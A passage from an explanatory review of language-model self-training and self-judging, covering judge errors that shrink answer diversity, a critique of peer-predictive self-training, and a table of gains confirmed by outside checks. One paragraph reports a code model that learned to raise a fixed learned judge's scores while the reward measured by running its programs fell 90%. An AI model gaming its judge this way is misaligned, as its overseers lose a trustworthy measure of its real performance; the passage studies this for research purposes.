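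A judge that favours a particular wrong answer can cause this. Suppose the model solves a question in 10% of its attempts, and the judge accepts its wrong answers twice as often as its right ones. If training reproduces the filtered answers exactly, each round halves the odds of a right answer, and accuracy on the question falls to 5.3% after one round and 2.7% after two. The chance of at least one right answer in 20 attempts falls from 88% to 66% and then 42%. On a question where the judge favours the right answer, accuracy rises just as quickly, so results for small k can improve at the same time.

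Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers used the answer key to select GSM8K answers, diversity didn't fall. When the 72B model judged the 7B model's answers, diversity fell because even the stronger judge accepted some popular wrong answers. The loss of diversity therefore came from errors in judging, and repeated training on the model's own answers wasn't enough to cause it.

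### Learning from the answers of other models

If a single model soon runs out of information, other models may be able to supply some. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer each question in a random order, each one seeing the earlier answers. They used the last answer as a reference, on the assumption that it combines what the group knows. Each earlier model then gets a score for its own answer:

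r = log p(reference | question, own answer) − log p(reference | question).

The score r is high if the model assigns the reference a much higher probability after reading its own answer. Each model then trains on its own answer with weight σ(−r/3), where σ keeps the weight between 0 and 1, so answers that predict the reference poorly get more weight.

Feng and colleagues describe the large weights as stronger corrections. But training a model on an answer makes it more likely to write that answer, so the rule as published most strongly reinforces the answers that agree least with the group. The gains may come from another source, because each model wrote its answer after reading the earlier ones, and training on that answer could pass on what the model had learned from them. A comparison with equal weights would show how much the scoring rule contributes.

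The method relies on checking being easier than solving, and Feng and colleagues argue for this from circuit complexity. They treat a chain of reasoning as a path through a graph whose points are intermediate conclusions and whose lines are valid steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can check a path because it can look up all the steps at once, but it probably can't find paths in arbitrarily large graphs. The proof that it can't relies on conjectures, much like the argument from P ≠ NP.

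This argument applies best to tasks where the prompt lists the valid steps or the model has memorised them. In mathematics, deciding whether a step is valid is often the hard part. The limit on layers also matters less for a model that writes a chain of thought. A transformer that can check a path in principle may still not learn to do so.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models. SimulEq and MultiArith contain word problems, and the MATH questions here all have whole-number answers. In ordinary self-training, each model trains on answers it wrote alone, while with voting it trains on an answer that matches its majority answer.

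| Training | SimulEq | MATH | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 26.0 | 64.5 |
| Ordinary self-training | 15.3 | 26.6 | 64.7 |
| Self-training with voting | 15.6 | 26.2 | 65.6 |
| Peer-predictive self-training | 18.6 | 28.1 | 68.8 |

All three models improved on all three sets, by 0.9 to 7.7 points when scored against an answer key. The smallest gain, for Gemma 2 2B on MultiArith, is well within the variation between runs. The models trained on the test questions, without the answers, so the results don't show that they would do better on new questions. Feng and colleagues report similar improvements for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

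The generation-verification gap, measured for each generator with its best judge, shrank by 26–40%. The judge's score here was just the probability it assigned to the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models got better or worse at giving verdicts.

As with the repeated rounds on GSM8K, the gains levelled off, this time within five passes through the questions. In the paper's mathematical model of the training, every language model reaches perfect accuracy if any of them starts above zero, but the real models stopped at 24–34% on MATH.

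### Where an outside check confirms the gain

A judge's own scores can't confirm an improvement, because training teaches the model to get high scores from that judge. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model to write programs, using a fixed learned judge to provide the reward. The judge's scores rose, but the reward measured by running the programs fell by 90%. When they continually updated the judge with test results for 10% of the programs, the model kept six times as much of the measured reward. Updating the judge with a language model's verdicts worked less well.

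The table therefore lists gains from self-judging with the check that confirmed each one. It leaves out models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because a program does the judging there.

| Task | Effect of self-judging | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | a few points from filtering or training, none from revision | answer key |
| Sudoku | 17 points from filtering for Qwen-2 72B, little or nothing for most other models | unique solution |
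| Blocksworld | 15 points from revision for GPT-4, 40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro | plan validator |
| Graph colouring | 14 points lost by GPT-4 | checking program |
| Facts | less than one point from filtering | accepted answers |
| Programs | repairs mostly worse than fresh attempts in 2024 | tests |
| Topic-based summaries | selected summary better than a random one | people's ratings |
| Stories | readers preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time | three annotators |

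The story result relied on criteria that people wrote. The table also leaves out DeepSeekMath-V2's contest proofs, because experts supplied the first labels for its verifier.

Other reported gains, such as those from the untrained model's picks among its own stories and DeepSeekMath-V2's on easier proof problems, are based only on models' judgments. Readers could check the story result, and mathematicians the proof result, by grading a sample of the same answers.
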